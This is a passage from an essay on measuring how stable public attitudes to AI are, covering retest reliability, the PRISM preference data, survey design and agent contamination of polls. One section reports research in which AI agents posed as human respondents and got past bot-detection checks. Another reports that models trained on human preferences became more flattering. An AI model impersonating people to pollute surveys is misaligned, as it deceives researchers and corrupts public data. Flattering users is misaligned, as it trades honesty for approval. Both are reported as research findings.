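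But showing people their own words makes agreement more likely. They can agree with one click, whereas disagreeing means admitting to inconsistency. Acquiescence bias may also have raised agreement. Some people may have thought the old text was good enough, even if they would now write something quite different. Many would probably have agreed with a stranger's description too, since few people object to an AI model that is truthful and polite. Kirk and colleagues could have tested this by showing some participants another person's text, or by asking everyone to write a new description before seeing the old one.

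The edits suggest less stability than the 92% agreement does. When Kirk and colleagues invited participants to edit their old descriptions to reflect their current preferences, 47% made changes. At least 39% of participants must therefore have agreed with their old description and then edited it. The edits averaged 121 characters among those who made any and 57 across all participants. Kirk and colleagues call them small, but 121 characters is about 20 words, and the original PRISM descriptions averaged only 40. Some of the edits only corrected spelling or grammar.

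Kirk and colleagues also sorted people's wishes into 20 themes. Only one, a desire for guidance that adapts to the user, became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%. This comparison is also biased towards finding stability, because more than half of the "2025" descriptions were the 2023 ones, left unedited.

PRISM-X provides another measure of consistency, within a single sitting. Participants talked to four AI models at once, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The top-rated model was also ranked first 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Both answers were about the same conversations, so a real change of preference can hardly explain the mismatches, though tied ratings might explain some. People probably wouldn't agree with themselves much more often than this after several months.

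People also gave flattering answers higher ratings. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score the answers from 1 to 10 for traits such as flattery and excessive agreement. Among conversations of the same length with the same scores for other traits, each extra point for flattery went with a rating 2.3 points higher. The increase was larger for specific, tailored answers, at 4.9 points. When the researchers trained models on the preferences people expressed in 2023, the models became about half a point more flattering.

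Someone can evidently endorse the same description of an ideal model two years later and still reward a model for flattering her. Alwin and Krosnick note more generally that a consistent answer may not measure what the researcher intended.

### No figures for regulation

Researchers have developed several standard sets of questions about general attitudes to AI. In *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI*, Vo, Chen and Woode retested two of these sets, neither of which is about regulation. They waited six months and included only people whose attitudes to AI had remained stable, which is a reasonable way to measure noise in the answers but can't show how many people changed their minds. Other retests of one of the sets have found correlations of about 0.7. With only two interviews, a correlation of that size could mean that the questions measured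 attitudes exactly and some people's attitudes changed, or that the answers were noisier and no attitudes changed.

For *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025 about their use of generative AI and their attitudes, knowledge and perceptions. Their description of the data gives no retest figures and doesn't mention regulation. But the design is well suited to Heise's method, because six waves contain four sets of three consecutive waves. If all four sets gave similar reliabilities, the method's assumptions would be easier to believe.

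No published study appears to give a test-retest figure for any question about AI regulation. The four-wave Finnish panel covered uses of AI, not laws about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed many of the same Americans twice in 2026, could easily report how many gave the same answer both times. A third interview would let it estimate how much of the switching was noise.

### When AI itself changes

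As AI changes, people asked about "AI in medicine" may think of an agent that prescribes drugs instead of software that reads X-rays. If some people answer differently for that reason, this would count as a change in attitude under Heise's formula, even if their principles stayed the same.

The formula can also miss change completely. Suppose everyone becomes one point more hostile to AI on a seven-point scale. Every correlation stays the same, so the formula shows no change even though the average has moved. Pollsters therefore need to check both averages and correlations, because either can miss a change that the other shows.

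Researchers can distinguish a change in people from a change in AI by asking about the same example in every survey wave, such as a program that rejects loan applications without human review. If answers about the loan program stay the same while answers about "AI" shift, people's idea of AI has probably changed more than their principles. This works less well over many years, because people may come to expect better decisions from the same kind of program.

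### Respondents that aren't people

A newer threat to repeated surveys is that some respondents may be AI agents. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) wrote a survey for humans about AI and gave it to nine AI agents. Each agent completed it 40 times on its own, posing as a person of a given age and sex.

Every agent failed at least one of the checks meant to detect it, but no single check caught them all. Cloudflare, a service that detects automated traffic, caught none. The agents' ratings of their own trust in and use of AI were fairly close to people's. Their written answers were the clearest sign that they were agents. These tests took place in early 2026, so today's agents are presumably harder to catch.

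Human participants earned £0.75 for this survey. The commercial agents cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey, and three agents built from freely available parts cost only electricity once they were running. Researchers have estimated that AI agents are still rare on most survey platforms, but Rilla and colleagues warn against using those estimates to predict how common agents will be now that cost is less of an obstacle.

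A few AI agents answering a poll would barely change its result. If 60% of people support a rule and 5% of respondents are agents that always say yes, the poll will show 62%. The damage to a repeated survey could be harder to notice. An agent that plays the same character each time might be more consistent than a person, which would make the questions look more reliable than they are. If someone answers the first wave and lets an agent answer the second, any difference between the answers will look like a change of mind. Panels that recruit people at random addresses should be better protected than websites anyone can join, although nothing stops a panel member from using an agent.

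### Designing questions to be asked again

The most direct remedy is to repeat questions. A pollster could ask about an AI pause at the beginning and end of a survey, with the answer options in a different order. Few people change their minds in 20 minutes, so most switching would be noise, unless the questions in between had influenced them. The pollster could ask again six months later, and any additional switching would be a rough measure of real change. A conjoint experiment could similarly show one pair of proposals twice with the sides swapped.

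Asking several questions about the same attitude also reduces noise, because independent errors partly cancel out. If each of k questions has reliability r, the standard formula for their average is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging three questions that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a score with a reliability of 0.75, and averaging five gives 0.83. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If every question asks people to agree with a pro-regulation statement, acquiescence bias will shift all the answers in the same direction and won't cancel out. Some of the statements should therefore oppose regulation.

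Longer questionnaires cost more and tire people. In *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)*, Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2025) reduce these problems by giving each person only some of the questions, in a pattern planned in advance. They tested their questions about specific uses of AI in work, healthcare and education on 1,084 Germans. A similar set about licences, audits and bans would help measure support for regulation.

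Smith reports that offering a "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who choose that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. This might remove some guesses, but Alwin and Krosnick did not find that it made the remaining answers more reliable. Seven-point scales that offered the option had an average reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for those that didn't, after adjusting for the time between interviews. Only three scales didn't offer it, so this is weak evidence that the option lowers reliability. Some people may choose "don't know" because they are torn or don't want to think, and would have given a meaningful answer if pressed. The option is still worth offering because the share who choose it is informative.

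Pollsters can also ask people how certain they are, whether they had thought about the issue before, and what might change their mind. People may not judge their own certainty very accurately, since Zaller and Feldman found that many don't seem to notice when they are torn. Pollsters can test this by checking whether people who say they are certain in one wave are more likely to repeat their answer in the next. If they are, asking about certainty could be a cheaper substitute for a second interview.

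Pollsters who interview the same people twice could publish the share who supported a policy both times, alongside the usual total. In the invented poll on an AI pause, 60% supported the pause in June, but only 48% supported it in both January and June.
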